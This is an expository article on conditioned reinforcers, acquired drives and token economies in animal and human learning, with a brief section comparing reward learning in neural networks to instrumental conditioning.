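# Conditioned reinforcers, acquired drives and functional autonomy: how useful things come to be wanted for themselves

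## What it means for a useful thing to become rewarding in itself

Dog trainers often use a clicker, a device that makes a short, sharp sound. The trainer clicks at the moment the dog sits, then gives it food. The click is useful to the dog only because food follows, but trainers generally assume that after enough pairings the dog comes to treat the click as a reward. Psychologists call such an event a conditioned reinforcer, or in older texts a "secondary reinforcer". It strengthens behaviour because the animal has met it together with something that was already reinforcing.

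The click is one example of a wider pattern. People and animals work for tokens, money, information and signals of safety, which were at first useful only for getting or avoiding something else. Psychologists have proposed explanations including conditioned reinforcement, acquired drives, habit and the "functional autonomy" of motives. These differ on whether the useful thing's value continues to depend on what it was useful for. The same question arises for neural networks, since a network trained by reward might go on pursuing something that was useful only for earning reward during training.

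We need a good deal of evidence to say that the dog now wants the click itself. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, distinguishes ends, which have value in themselves, from means, which are useful only for reaching an end. A dog that sits for clicks because it expects food is using the click as a means. The click would be an end only if the dog worked for clicks even when it expected no food or did not want any.

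### Conditioning, reinforcers and extinction

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event goes with another, regardless of what the animal does. In the standard example, Pavlov's hungry dogs responded to food on first contact and later came to respond to its sight and smell (Burton and Balleine, 2022, *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*). A neutral event such as a bell can also come to make a dog salivate if food regularly follows it. The bell is then a conditioned stimulus, and the salivation it produces is a conditioned response.

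In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. A dog that gets food for sitting but not for standing sits more often. For a hungry animal, food is a primary reinforcer, meaning it strengthens behaviour without the animal having to learn anything about food first.

Clicker training combines the two procedures. Trainers first "charge" the clicker through Pavlovian conditioning, repeatedly sounding it and giving the dog food without asking the dog to do anything. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) gave each puppy in their clicker groups twenty such pairings with pieces of hot dog. They then started to click and feed the puppies for doing something, such as sitting still for a set number of seconds.

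Extinction is the decline that follows when the reinforcer stops coming. If the trainer no longer feeds the dog for sitting, the dog sits less. If the trainer keeps clicking without food, the click also loses its power to reinforce. This makes conditioned reinforcers awkward to study, because testing them without food weakens them. In an early experiment, B. F. Skinner paired a click with food for rats, which then learned to press a lever that produced the click alone. Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020) note in *What's in a Click?* that every click without food was also an extinction trial.

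Burton and Balleine distinguish reinforcement from reward. In their usage, reinforcement strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so that the situation comes to trigger the response. Reward strengthens the link between an action and its outcome, so that the animal acts to get the outcome. An event could therefore strengthen a behaviour without being something the animal is trying to obtain.

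### Schedules of reinforcement

Outside the laboratory, few actions are rewarded every time. Experimenters imitate this with schedules, which are rules for when a response earns a reinforcer. Ratio schedules are based on the number of responses. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a rat might get a pellet for every tenth press. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number varies around an average. In one clicker experiment, dogs got food after an average of two touches of a traffic cone, sometimes after one and sometimes after several.

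On interval schedules, reward depends on time as well as on responses. On a fixed-interval schedule of two minutes, the first press after two minutes produces a pellet, and earlier presses do nothing. On a variable-interval schedule, the wait is unpredictable. Checking for a reply to a letter is similar, because someone has to look to find it, but looking more often does not make it arrive sooner.

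*A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* exactly defines the idealized random versions of these schedules. A random-ratio schedule rewards each response with a fixed probability q, so a reward takes 1/q responses on average. A random-interval schedule makes a reward available with a fixed probability r in each second, which takes 1/r seconds on average, and the reward then stays available until the next response. Doubling the number of presses on a ratio schedule therefore doubles the food, but on an interval schedule with an average wait of sixty seconds, a rat that already presses once a second would save at most half a second per pellet by pressing twice as fast.

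Schedules also affect how long behaviour lasts once reinforcement ends. An animal trained on a variable schedule usually keeps pressing for longer than one that earned food with every press. The change is obvious to the animal that was always rewarded, but the other has been through many unrewarded stretches, and the start of extinction resembles another of them. This can explain its persistence without supposing that it has come to enjoy pressing.

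### Three claims and the tests that bear on them

The claim that the click has become rewarding in itself can mean three things. The weakest version is that the click reinforces behaviour while it still leads to food. A stronger version is that the behaviour persists after the click stops leading to food. The strongest is that the dog seeks the click when food is gone or unwanted, and will find a new way to get it if the old one stops working. People often treat evidence for one version as if it supported another.

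The new-response test helps determine whether the click reinforces at all. *The amygdala* describes the usual form. Experimenters first pair a tone with food, then give the animal two levers it has never used. One lever produces the tone, the other does nothing, and neither produces food. Presses on the other lever show how much the animal presses out of restlessness. If it presses the tone lever more, the tone has reinforced a response that food never reinforced.

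The test is easy to run badly. Dorey and Cox (2018), in *Function matters*, describe a study in which 48 horses learned to press a lever for grain. For half of them, a buzzer sounded before the grain arrived. The researchers later used the buzzer to teach all the horses to press a flap, and the horses that had heard it with grain pressed more. Dorey and Cox object that the horses pressed both the lever and the flap with their noses, so they may have carried over an old response. The control horses had learned the same nose push and pressed the flap less, so the objection is not decisive. But the buzzer had been part of the lever task for only one group and may have prompted the old response, so teaching the horses to pull a rope would have been a better test.

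There is little evidence that clickers act as conditioned reinforcers in animal training. Dorey and Cox concluded that published research had not shown that they do. Four of the five controlled studies they counted found no advantage in adding a click, or a similar signal, to food. The fifth found that dwarf goats learned faster with a signal, but it also used a separate tone for mistakes, which could explain the difference. Gilchrist and colleagues later found no significant difference between food alone and food with a click in three experiments with shelter puppies. Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues did find a medium-sized effect when they pooled six studies, but they compared training with a period of no training, so food may account for much of the effect. These results don't prove that a click cannot reinforce, because food came almost at once in the controlled studies, which left the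 click little to add. Trainers value the click most when they cannot deliver food quickly, for instance to an animal some distance away.

Even a well-controlled new-response test doesn't show why the animal works for the signal. A rat may press a lever for a tone because it still expects food to follow, in which case the tone is only a means to food.

An extinction test measures how long a behaviour continues after the experimenter stops the food. In a study that Dorey and Cox review, dogs that still heard a click each time they touched a cone kept touching it longer than dogs that now got nothing. The click may have kept them going, or they may just have been slower to notice that the food had stopped, because less had changed for them. Gilchrist and colleagues add that the sound may have excited the dogs, or that frustration may have played a part.

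More generally, persistence alone is poor evidence of a new motive, because habit or the original motive can also produce it. A habit, in the technical sense, is a response that a situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth, such as reaching for the light switch during a power cut. Rigoli describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine that shows how the original motive can sustain a behavior. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed some of them until they were full and tested all of them with no food coming from the lever. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When presses again produced food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had only ever eaten that food while hungry, and had to taste it on a full stomach to learn that it was now worth little. Until then they were still working for food they valued, so their pressing was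 neither a habit nor a sign of a new desire.

Stopping a behavior also does not show that the motive is absent. A dog that stops sitting when sitting no longer produces clicks has learned that sitting doesn't work, but it may want clicks as much as before. The only way to find out is to give it another way to get them.

The devaluation test gives better evidence of what the animal is working for. The experimenter makes the outcome unwanted after training and then checks whether the behaviour continues. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink got 45 minutes of access either to that flavour or to a different one. They were then given the lever but no drink. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Their pressing was therefore goal-directed: it depended on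 what they expected the lever to bring and how much they wanted it at the time. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that experimenters withhold the outcome during the test because the animal could otherwise learn from receiving it again. A drop in pressing could then come from that new learning instead of from what the animal already knew.

When behaviour does not drop after devaluation, the result is harder to interpret. The response may be a habit, or the animal may want something other than the devalued outcome. The devaluation may also have failed, as it did at first with Balleine's full rats. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

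The most informative experiments combine devaluation with a new response. Rigoli relies on one by John Parkinson and colleagues, in which rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. Finally, the rats were given a lever that produced only the cue, and they pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable as such. The experiment counts heavily against the idea that the rats wanted the cue only as a route to sugar, and since the lever was new, an old lever-pressing habit cannot explain the result. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* likewise treats conditioned reinforcement as a good measure of a cue's own value, because devaluing the reward does not normally affect such reinforcement.

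This result does not establish that the rats were actively seeking the cue. If reinforcement can strengthen a response without giving the animal a goal, as Burton and Balleine hold, the cue might have strengthened lever-pressing in rats that were not trying to produce it. To test this, an experimenter could make the cue itself unpleasant and see whether pressing falls, or disconnect the lever and see whether the rats take another route to the cue that they already know about.

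### How reward changes a neural network

Reward training of a neural network broadly resembles instrumental conditioning. The network serves as a policy, the part of an agent that turns observations into actions, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest methods, which OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* and Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* explain for students, the policy acts for a while and the training program adds up the reward. The program then calculates how to change the weights to make those actions more probable in the same situations, and moves the weights in that direction by an amount that depends on the reward: θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s), where θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, R for the total reward, and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. Practical versions usually compare R with a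 learned estimate of the expected reward, so that a result below the estimate makes the actions less probable. The network need never receive the reward as an input. *Models don't get reward* compares the process to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. The reward's effect remains in the changed weights, which developers usually hold fixed once training ends, as both *SoftModel* (2026) and Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, observe.

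A dog trained to sit for food eventually stops sitting when the food stops, but withholding reward from a neural network whose weights are fixed cannweaken nothing stored in them. The network's behaviour can still change through what it observes or stores in an external memory. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such memories, raised an agent's success on simulated banking tasks to 1.6 times the baseline without changing its weights, by letting it store lessons drawn from a one-bit verdict on each attempt. Without new information, a network that keeps collecting something useless may only be repeating what training left in place. To learn whether it is pursuing the thing, experimenters have to block its usual route and see whether it finds another.

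## Conditioned reinforcers: what gives them strength and how long they last

Since the 1930s, experimenters have given animals new ways to obtain useful signals. Psychologists still disagree about what the animals' efforts show, partly because a signal can change behaviour in more than one way. A signal is a conditioned reinforcer only if it strengthens the behaviour it follows, and does so because it was previously paired with another reinforcer. A rat in a dark box will often press a lever that turns on a lamp even if the lamp has never been paired with food, so a lamp can reinforce pressing without being a conditioned reinforcer.

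A discriminative stimulus comes before a response and indicates when or where the response will be rewarded. For example, people who see an "open" sign on a shop try the door, but the sign does not necessarily reward what they were doing just before they saw it.

The noise of a food dispenser could reinforce a rat's lever presses, because it follows them, and could also be a cue to go to the food tray, because it comes before the rat goes there. If rats press more when pressing makes the noise, the noise may have reinforced the presses, or it may have kept prompting the rats to go to the tray, which happened to be next to the lever. A yoked control helps to separate these explanations. It is a second animal that hears the noise exactly as often as its partner but cannot produce it by pressing. A further group, for which the noise was never paired with food, shows how much pressing the noise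 causes by itself.

### Two experiments from 1938

Skinner's experiment with the click used four hungry rats and a dispenser that made a noise whenever it released a pellet. He let each rat hear the noise and find food sixty times, until it went to the tray readily. He then emptied the dispenser and connected it to a lever. Pressing had never earned these rats any food, and now it produced only the noise. The rats pressed a considerable number of times before they slowed down. They pressed about as many times in total as rats that had earned a comparable number of pellets by pressing and then stopped receiving them, but they never pressed as fast. Skinner compared their records to flattened extinction curves.

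Prével, Rivière and colleagues call Skinner's experiment perhaps the most representative demonstration of conditioned reinforcement in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Backward Association*. The demonstration was incomplete because, without yoked partners, Skinner could not rule out that the noise had simply kept the rats moving around the lever and the tray. The later design with a second, silent lever addresses this problem better.

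The dispenser's noise also helped Skinner explain why rats in his other experiments often went from almost no pressing to rapid pressing after a single pellet. "I had unwittingly conditioned the sound of the dispenser as a reinforcer," he wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty*. The rat heard the noise as it pressed but still had to get to the food, and such delays usually slow learning. Feng (2016) notes in *How clicker training works* that a signal during the delay can reduce this effect, and cites rat experiments that G. Robert Grice published in 1948.

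In the same year, Richard Bugelski measured how long a click could keep an old response going, whereas Skinner had measured whether a noise could establish a new one. Bugelski's rats had already learned to press a lever that clicked and delivered food. He then stopped the food for all of them but kept the click for some, and those rats pressed more before giving up.

Bugelski's result is easy to explain without assuming that the click was a reinforcer. Animals respond less when a situation stops resembling the one in which they learned, which psychologists call generalization decrement. The rats with a silent lever had lost both the food and the click, so their situation had changed more than that of the rats that still heard the click. In a related argument in 1953, M. E. Bitterman and colleagues proposed that the more extinction resembles training, the longer an animal takes to notice that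 anything has changed. They called this the discrimination hypothesis.

The click may also have acted as a cue. Each click could have sent a rat to the tray, where it was well placed to press again. Skinner's observations suggest that this is not the full explanation, because his rats nearly always went to the tray after pressing even when he had disconnected the dispenser and the lever made no sound. Still, Bugelski's design cannot rule out either explanation, and neither requires the rat to find the click rewarding. Skinner's design rules out the first, because his rats had no earlier experience of pressing for food that extinction could have resembled.

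### Chains of signals

The 1938 tests weaken the conditioned reinforcer whose strength they measure. Psychologists avoided this problem by continuing to provide food and having the animal work for signals that lead to it. Tokens, which have their own section, and chain schedules both work this way.

In a simple chain, a pigeon faces a key lit red. The first peck after one minute turns the key green. The first peck after a minute of green brings grain, and the key then turns red again. Pecking at red never produces grain directly. Its only immediate result is the green light, so the green light is a plausible reinforcer for those pecks. Green is also a discriminative stimulus for the pecks that produce grain, so one light has both of the roles described above.

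The usual comparison is a tandem schedule, which has the same two waits and the same two required pecks, but the key stays one colour throughout. Any difference in pecking must come from the colours, since the bird does the same work for the same food.

A long chain schedule with many colours keeps a bird working less well than a long tandem schedule, so signals do not simply add reinforcement. In their 1962 review of conditioned reinforcement, Roger Kelleher and Lewis Gollub discussed Gollub's experiments with chains of five one-minute links. When each link had its own colour, the pigeons paused for so long in the early links that they nearly stopped pecking there, even though a few minutes of occasional pecking would have brought food. The birds kept pecking when all five links had the same colour.

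The collapse makes sense if we work backwards from the food. The fifth colour comes on at least one minute before grain, the fourth at least two minutes before, and the second at least four. Pecking at the first colour produces only the second, and grain has never immediately followed the second. Suppose, for illustration, that each colour is worth half as much as the event it leads to. The fifth colour would then be worth half as much as grain and the second only a sixteenth as much, so the second would be a weak reward for pecking at the first.

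The first colour also signals that food is far off, because it appears just after the bird has eaten, when the next meal is always at least five minutes away. A bird on the tandem schedule gets no such signal, because it sees the same colour whether food is five minutes or a few seconds away. The early colours in the chain are therefore weak both because they lead to other weak colours and because they reliably mark the time when food is furthest off. These results give no sign that a step becomes attractive in itself just because the bird has to pass through it hundreds of times.

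Second-order schedules get around part of this problem by using the same brief signal at every step. The experimenter treats completing a whole schedule, such as a fixed interval, as a single response and requires several completions for food. Behaviorist Book Club's *Conditioned reinforcement in second-order schedules* describes the version that Kelleher published in 1966. Pigeons saw a light for 0.7 seconds each time they completed an interval, but they had to complete many intervals before the light came with grain. If the intervals lasted four minutes and grain followed every fifteenth, for example, a bird would need at least an hour to earn each meal.

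Birds on such schedules typically peck slowly at the start of each interval and faster towards its end, as they would if food came at the end of each. In 1971 Alan Stubbs reported similar patterns with brief stimuli that never accompanied food, so the pattern alone does not show that the flash has become a conditioned reinforcer. A flash that marks the end of one interval also marks the start of the next, when pecking is useless, so it can affect when birds peck without rewarding them for pecking. To attribute the pecking to conditioned reinforcement, an experimenter has to show that a flash that goes with food maintains more pecking than an equally regular flash that does not.

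### Delay reduction

Long chains suggest that a signal's strength depends on how far it is from food. In 1969 Edmund Fantino proposed that it depends instead on how much closer food becomes when the signal appears. His theory, called delay reduction, came from experiments on choice.

The procedure has two chains side by side. In the initial links, a pigeon can peck at either of two white keys, each with its own variable-interval schedule. When a peck on the left key meets its schedule, that key turns, say, green and the right key goes dark. The bird then completes the left chain's terminal link to get grain. A peck that meets the right key's schedule leads to a red light and a different terminal link. The share of initial-link pecks that go to the left key measures how well green reinforces pecking compared with red.

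As Prével and colleagues give the theory in its simplest form, the strength of a signal A depends on (T − t_A)/T. T is the average time to food, and t_A is the time from the start of the signal to food. For choices between two chains, T runs from the start of the initial links, and Fantino's formula for the share of pecks on the left key is:

share on left = (T − t_L) / [(T − t_L) + (T − t_R)]

This applies as long as both signals bring food closer. If only one does, the theory predicts that the bird will peck only on that side.

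In one example, two initial links each have an average interval of 60 seconds, and the terminal links last 30 seconds on the left and 90 seconds on the right. Both initial timers run at once, so a terminal link becomes available every 30 seconds on average. The two terminal links come up equally often, so their average length is 60 seconds. T is therefore 30 + 60 = 90 seconds. The green light cuts the expected wait from 90 seconds to 30, a reduction of 60. The red light leaves it at 90, a reduction of zero. The predicted share on the left is 60/(60 + 0), or 1.

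The reason for this prediction is that accepting the red light doesn't bring grain any sooner on average. A bird that accepts red will wait 90 seconds for grain. If it instead ignores the right key and holds out for green, it will wait an average of 60 seconds for green and another 30 for grain, which is also 90.

If both initial links are lengthened to 600 seconds, a terminal link becomes available every 300 seconds on average, so T is 300 + 60 = 360. Green reduces the wait by 330 seconds and red by 270, so the predicted share on the left is 330/600, or 0.55. The red light still comes 90 seconds before grain, but it is now nearly as good as green because either light means a much shorter wait.

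Fantino also compared two chains with the same average total time. One had an initial link averaging 90 seconds and a terminal link averaging 30, and the other had these reversed. If only total time mattered, pigeons would have had no preference. The two initial timers together produce a terminal link every 22.5 seconds on average, and three out of four of these are the 90-second link. The average terminal link therefore lasts 75 seconds, and T is 22.5 + 75 = 97.5 seconds. The formula predicts a share of 67.5/(67.5 + 7.5) = 0.90 for the chain with the short terminal link. Prével and colleagues report that Fantino found a large preference for this chain.

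The main qualitative prediction, that preference for the shorter terminal link weakens as the initial links get longer, has also held up. The theory's numerical predictions are less reliable. Pigeons rarely abandon the worse side completely, and later versions of the theory added terms for how often each chain delivers food and how sensitive each animal is to the difference. In a test with undergraduates, who chose between chains with equal expected times to reinforcement, the 1969 and 1971 versions explained none of the variation in choice. A modified delay-reduction equation with sensitivity and bias parameters fitted best, but adjustable parameters make a close fit easier to achieve.

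One rival, Randolph Grace's contextual choice model, starts with the ratio of the two terminal waits and raises it to a power. That power is the average time in the terminal links divided by the average time in the initial links. In the first example above, the waits differ by a factor of three and the power is 60/30, or 2, so the model predicts nine pecks on the left for each peck on the right. The table compares the two models and a simple rule in which preference depends only on the ratio of the terminal waits. Grace's adjustable parameters are set to 1.

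| Average interval in each initial link | Average time to food | Delay reduction | Contextual choice | Ratio of terminal waits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 90 s | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 120 s | 120 s | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 600 s | 360 s | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The two models make nearly the same predictions over much of this range, so an experiment that supports one often supports the other. In James Mazur's competing hyperbolic value-added model, a signal's value falls steeply over the first seconds of delay and then more gradually, and preference depends on how much value each terminal link adds to that of the initial links.

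A different kind of experiment does separate delay reduction from the models of Grace and Mazur. Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, let pigeons peck either of two keys to see a light that meant food was available on a third. They varied how often each key produced the light without changing the rate of food. The pigeons divided their pecks largely according to how often each key produced the light. Delay reduction cannot explain this result because it has no term for how often signals appear when the rate of food stays the same, whereas the other two models can accommodate it.

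In all three models, a signal's power depends on its surroundings as well as on its own history with food. This fits poorly with the idea that pairing gives the signal a fixed value that it keeps from one setting to another.

### What happens when the food stops

All these schedules still end in food. When experimenters withhold food altogether, a signal that has always come with it usually loses its power quickly. Skinner's four rats slowed down within the first session. But the rate of decline depends on how the signal was trained and tested. In one set of experiments, rats that could press for a trained signal during one unbroken hour had stopped by the end, while rats given the same hour as four separate 15-minute sessions were still pressing at a high rate in the last session.

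The breaks probably matter because extinction partly reverses with time. Skinner left one rat for two days after it had nearly stopped pressing for food, and when it returned it pressed many times faster than it had at the end of the first session. A signal that seems to have lost its strength by the end of a test may therefore regain some by the next day.

A signal can also lose its power if it appears without the reward, even when the animal has done nothing to produce it. The course text *Resistance to Extinction* describes an experiment by John Seward and Nissim Levy with rats that had learned to run to a box for food. The experimenters put some of the rats directly into the empty box. When later tested in the runway, these rats gave up running sooner than the others, although all their runs before the test had been rewarded. The box's loss of value had weakened the behaviour that led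 to it. This result would be expected if the box had been reinforcing the running, but also if the rats had been running because they expected food.

In 1957 Donald Zimmerman published a way to make conditioned reinforcers last much longer. He sounded a buzzer before giving water to thirsty rats. At first water followed every buzz, but he gradually gave it less often, until most buzzes were not followed by water. He then gave the rats a lever that sounded the buzzer but delivered no water. He made the buzzer intermittent too, so that a rat eventually had to press many times for each buzz. The rats kept pressing over repeated sessions, for far longer than Skinner's had.

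Both changes help. With the second, the rat hears fewer buzzes per hundred presses, so the buzzer has fewer chances to extinguish. The first makes a buzz without water ordinary. If water follows one buzz in ten at random, a run of ten buzzes will bring no water about a third of the time, even though the arrangement hasn't changed. If water follows half of them, the chance of such a run is about one in a thousand. If water has followed every buzz, a single buzz without it is already a change.

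This arithmetic is also the basis for the main objection to reading Zimmerman's result as lasting reward value. A rat trained this way has good reason to think that water might still come. It may be pressing for the buzzer because it takes the buzzer to be occasionally useful, just as someone might keep buying tickets from a lottery that has secretly stopped paying out. If so, the rats would be persisting because they had not yet learned that the water had stopped.

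Another objection concerns a second procedure that Zimmerman published in 1959. Rats first learned that a buzzer sounded when a door opened onto a runway with food at the far end. In the test, pressing a lever sounded the buzzer and opened the door, and the rats pressed many times although the food was gone. But the buzzer may not have been needed. Wike and Platt, in *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing*, found no significant difference between rats whose presses produced the buzzer and access to the runway and rats whose presses produced access alone. Getting out of a small box, or having somewhere to run, may have been reward enough. They also found no significant effect of whether the original food or the later signal had been intermittent. Persistence in this apparatus is therefore poor evidence that the buzzer or the intermittency made a difference, although a null result does not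 prove that they made none.

How long a signal lasts is also different from how powerful it is. In experiments that Ben Williams and Roger Dunn published in 1991, rats and pigeons had to learn which of two choices was correct, then relearn it each time the experimenters reversed the answer. A one-second tone came with the food. When only half of the correct choices earned food, playing the tone alone after the other half greatly reduced both the animals' errors and the number of food deliveries they needed. The tone partly replaced food, but it did so less well when the experimenters reduced its pairing with food from 50% to 33%. Pairing a signal with food less often may therefore make it last longer without food but also make it a poorer substitute for food.

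### Signposts

One response to these difficulties is to deny that the signals reinforce anything. Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, explored the possibility that they are signposts, or means to an end. A driver who wants to reach a town uses signs to get there, and takes the turnings that lead to those signs more and more reliably. An observer who didn't know about the town might mistakenly think that the signs were rewarding the driver.

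Rigoli's account of decision-making makes the disagreement more precise. Rigoli distinguishes a transition function, which holds beliefs about what leads to what, from a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Chocolate might have a value of ten and the fridge a value of zero, but a person will still go to the fridge because they believe that opening it leads to chocolate. On the signpost account, pairing a light with food changes only the transition function, whereas on the account Rigoli favours, it can also give the light a value of its own.

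Shahan's evidence came from a measure that Nevin and Grace (2000) had developed in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* to separate how fast an animal responds from how hard its responding is to disrupt. Suppose a pigeon pecks a red key 100 times a minute and a green key 50 times. When the experimenter feeds it before the session, the rates drop to 60 and 40. The bird still pecks red faster, but its pecking at green is more resistant to change, since it keeps 80% of its original rate there and only 60% at red. Nevin and Grace compare rate to the velocity of a moving body and resistance to its mass, and treat resistance as the better measure of a response's strength.

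Behaviour reinforced with food usually becomes harder to disrupt as the rate of reinforcement goes up. Larger helpings can have the same effect. In *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement* (2008), pigeons earned two seconds of access to food during one signal and eight seconds during another. In extinction, they kept pecking longer during the signal for the larger helping. If conditioned reinforcers strengthen behaviour as food does, more of them should also make behaviour harder to disrupt.

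Shahan and Podlesnik (2005), in *Rate of Conditioned Reinforcement Affects Observing Rate But Not Resistance to Change*, studied pigeons that could peck a key to find out whether food was currently available. When the key produced the food signal more often, the birds pecked it faster, but their pecking was no harder to disrupt.

The frequency of food did affect the same kind of behaviour. Shahan, Magee and Dobberstein (2003), in *The Resistance to Change of Observing*, found that pigeons pecked for information more often when no food was available than when it was, but that their pecking was harder to disrupt when food was available. Here too, the higher rate of pecking went with lower resistance to disruption.

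Podlesnik, Ward and colleagues (2009), in *Resistance to change and frequency of response-dependent stimuli uncorrelated with reinforcement*, tested signals that had no relation to food. In their first experiment, adding these signals as consequences of responding made responding more resistant to disruption. An increase in resistance after adding a signal therefore need not come from the signal's history with a reward. But when the same animals received the signals often in one condition and rarely in another, responding was more resistant in the condition where they were rare, so the signals did not work like extra food.

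In Peter Killeen's related view, signals focus the behaviour that leads up to a reward and guide the behaviour that follows. He allows that a well-practised response can eventually become independent of its original motive, but the response is then a habit, and the signal has not come to be valued for itself.

### Objections to the signpost account

If a conditioned reinforcer works as a signpost, a signal that arrives just after a reward should not reinforce, because it gives no warning of the reward. Prével and colleagues tested this with fifty people. Participants faced a computer timer set to 180 minutes and could leave when it reached zero. They first had to choose between two keys. Twelve clicks on one took three minutes off the timer, while clicks on the other took off nothing. In training, the main group saw a coloured disc a tenth of a second after each time reduction, and a different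 disc after outcomes without a reduction. In the final phase, clicking produced only the discs.

If one time reduction comes after another, the disc that follows the first could also signal the second. To guard against this, the experimenters alternated the two kinds of trial in a further group, so that a trial without a reduction always came after a trial with one. The other disc was then closer to the coming reduction, and both the signpost account and delay reduction predict that participants should prefer it. In a third version, the experimenters showed this other disc during the wait before each reduction, which again made it the better signal.

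Prével and colleagues report that the backward signals acted as conditioned reinforcers for people's choices in the final phase. This counts against the view that a signal must predict a reward to become reinforcing, and in favour of the older idea that occurring close to a reward is enough. But each group had only ten people, and the disc came so soon after the message announcing the reduction that people may have taken it for part of the announcement. They had also been told that their task was to earn time, which could have led them to pick the disc they connected with success. A similar result in animals would avoid that last problem. Prével and colleagues cite one backward experiment with rats, by Kouji Urushihara, but it used resistance to extinction and so shares some of the weaknesses of Bugelski's design.

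The tone in the experiments by Williams and Dunn is another difficulty for the signpost account. On many trials it led to no food, yet it helped the animals learn. A defender could answer that the tone followed only correct choices, so it still signaled which choice was right. But a defender who says this gives up the claim that such signals guide only what comes next. The tone came after a choice and affected how the animal made that choice the next time, which is close to what psychologists have always meant by reinforcement.

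A less likely explanation is that the signals merely draw attention to a choice and make it easier to remember, which psychologists call marking. In later experiments, pigeons had to wait six seconds for grain after a correct choice. They learned well when a light came on only after correct choices and stayed on for the whole wait. When the light followed both correct and incorrect choices, it marked every choice, but the pigeons did about as badly as with no light.

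Resistance to change is also not a pure measure of reinforcement, even when the reinforcer is primary. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* reviews experiments in which larger rewards made behaviour more resistant and others in which the effect depended on the context, and adds human experiments in which the amount of reward sometimes made no difference. If the size of a food reward can have no effect on resistance, then finding that extra signals have no effect on it is weaker evidence that they do not reinforce. Shahan later helped to undermine momentum theory, the theory behind the measure. In 2016 he and Andrew Craig reported that it failed to account for how reinforcement rate affects resurgence, the return of an old response when a newer one is no longer reinforced.

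Shahan's 2010 argument extended beyond conditioned reinforcers to food. He took seriously the suggestion that food does not strengthen responses either, and only indicates to the animal where to find more. If so, failing to strengthen behaviour would not distinguish clicks and lights from food, and the useful question would be what the animal is trying to get.

Since then, the dispute has largely been about whether "response strength" explains anything. David Palmer defends it as a way to interpret behaviour in situations too complex for anyone to calculate the probability of each response. Peter Killeen and Scott Hall treated it as a hidden factor behind several measurements, including how fast and how persistently an animal responds. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* objects that response rate matched the hidden factor perfectly in their model, so the factor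 adds little. It also points out that some researchers measure strength by both rate and resistance to change, while others use the word for a change in rate without saying whether they mean anything more. It concludes that further experiments cannot settle the dispute until psychologists say what strength is supposed to be, and it proposes replacing the idea with a mathematical model in which consequences select among behaviours somewhat as natural selection acts on organisms.

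Much of this does not help answer whether a useful thing becomes wanted in itself. Shahan and Podlesnik's pigeons could have valued the food signal without their pecking becoming any harder to disrupt, and pecking that was very hard to disrupt could have been a habit. Rigoli, who argues for acquired value, therefore relies on rats that worked for a cue after experimenters had made the sugar water it signalled unattractive. Rats that valued the cue only as a guide to the sugar water would have had no obvious reason to work for it then.

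## Tokens and money: reinforcers that stand for many others

Most of the signals described so far led to a single reinforcer, such as grain or water, but much of what people work for leads to many. A conditioned reinforcer linked to two or more other reinforcers is called a generalized conditioned reinforcer. Money is the standard example. Skinner also counted attention and approval, because people who give them tend to provide other reinforcers too. Researchers usually study tokens, which are objects or symbols that an animal or person earns and later exchanges. The reinforcer a token buys is called its backup reinforcer.

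In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner claimed that generalized reinforcers resist satiation, the loss of a reinforcer's power when an animal has had enough of it. A token that buys only food should be worth little after a large meal, but one that buys food or water is still worth earning if the animal is thirsty. According to *Token reinforcement* (Hackenberg, 2018), Skinner's reason was that the animal's needs at a given moment are unlikely to matter much.

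Skinner also claimed that a generalized reinforcer can eventually work without any backup. This matters more than resistance to satiation for whether useful things come to be wanted for themselves, because a token that resists satiation may just be a very useful means. In a 1969 passage in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (B. F. Skinner Foundation), Skinner wrote that money reinforces people even when they do not exchange it. But people with savings can still buy food with them, so saving does not show that money would reinforce people if they could not spend it.

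### Chimpanzees and poker chips

In the 1930s John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave them grapes. The chimpanzees then learned to work for the chips, and they came to prefer chips that operated the machine to chips that got them nothing. In 1937 John Cowles showed that chimpanzees could also learn something new when rewarded with chips. He gave them problems such as learning which of several boxes to choose, and rewarded correct answers with chips that they could exchange only later. They did better with chips they could exchange for food than with chips they could not. This is a form of new-response test, although the chimpanzees still got food in the end.

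Wolfe also tested whether the value of a chip depended on what the animal needed. DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues report in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* that he offered three chimpanzees a choice between black chips, which bought peanuts, and yellow chips, which bought water. The animals had been deprived of either food or water for sixteen hours, and Wolfe switched between the two every two days. They generally chose the chips that bought what they were missing. The preference was stronger in other chimpanzees that had gone 24 hours without one and had just had their fill of the other.

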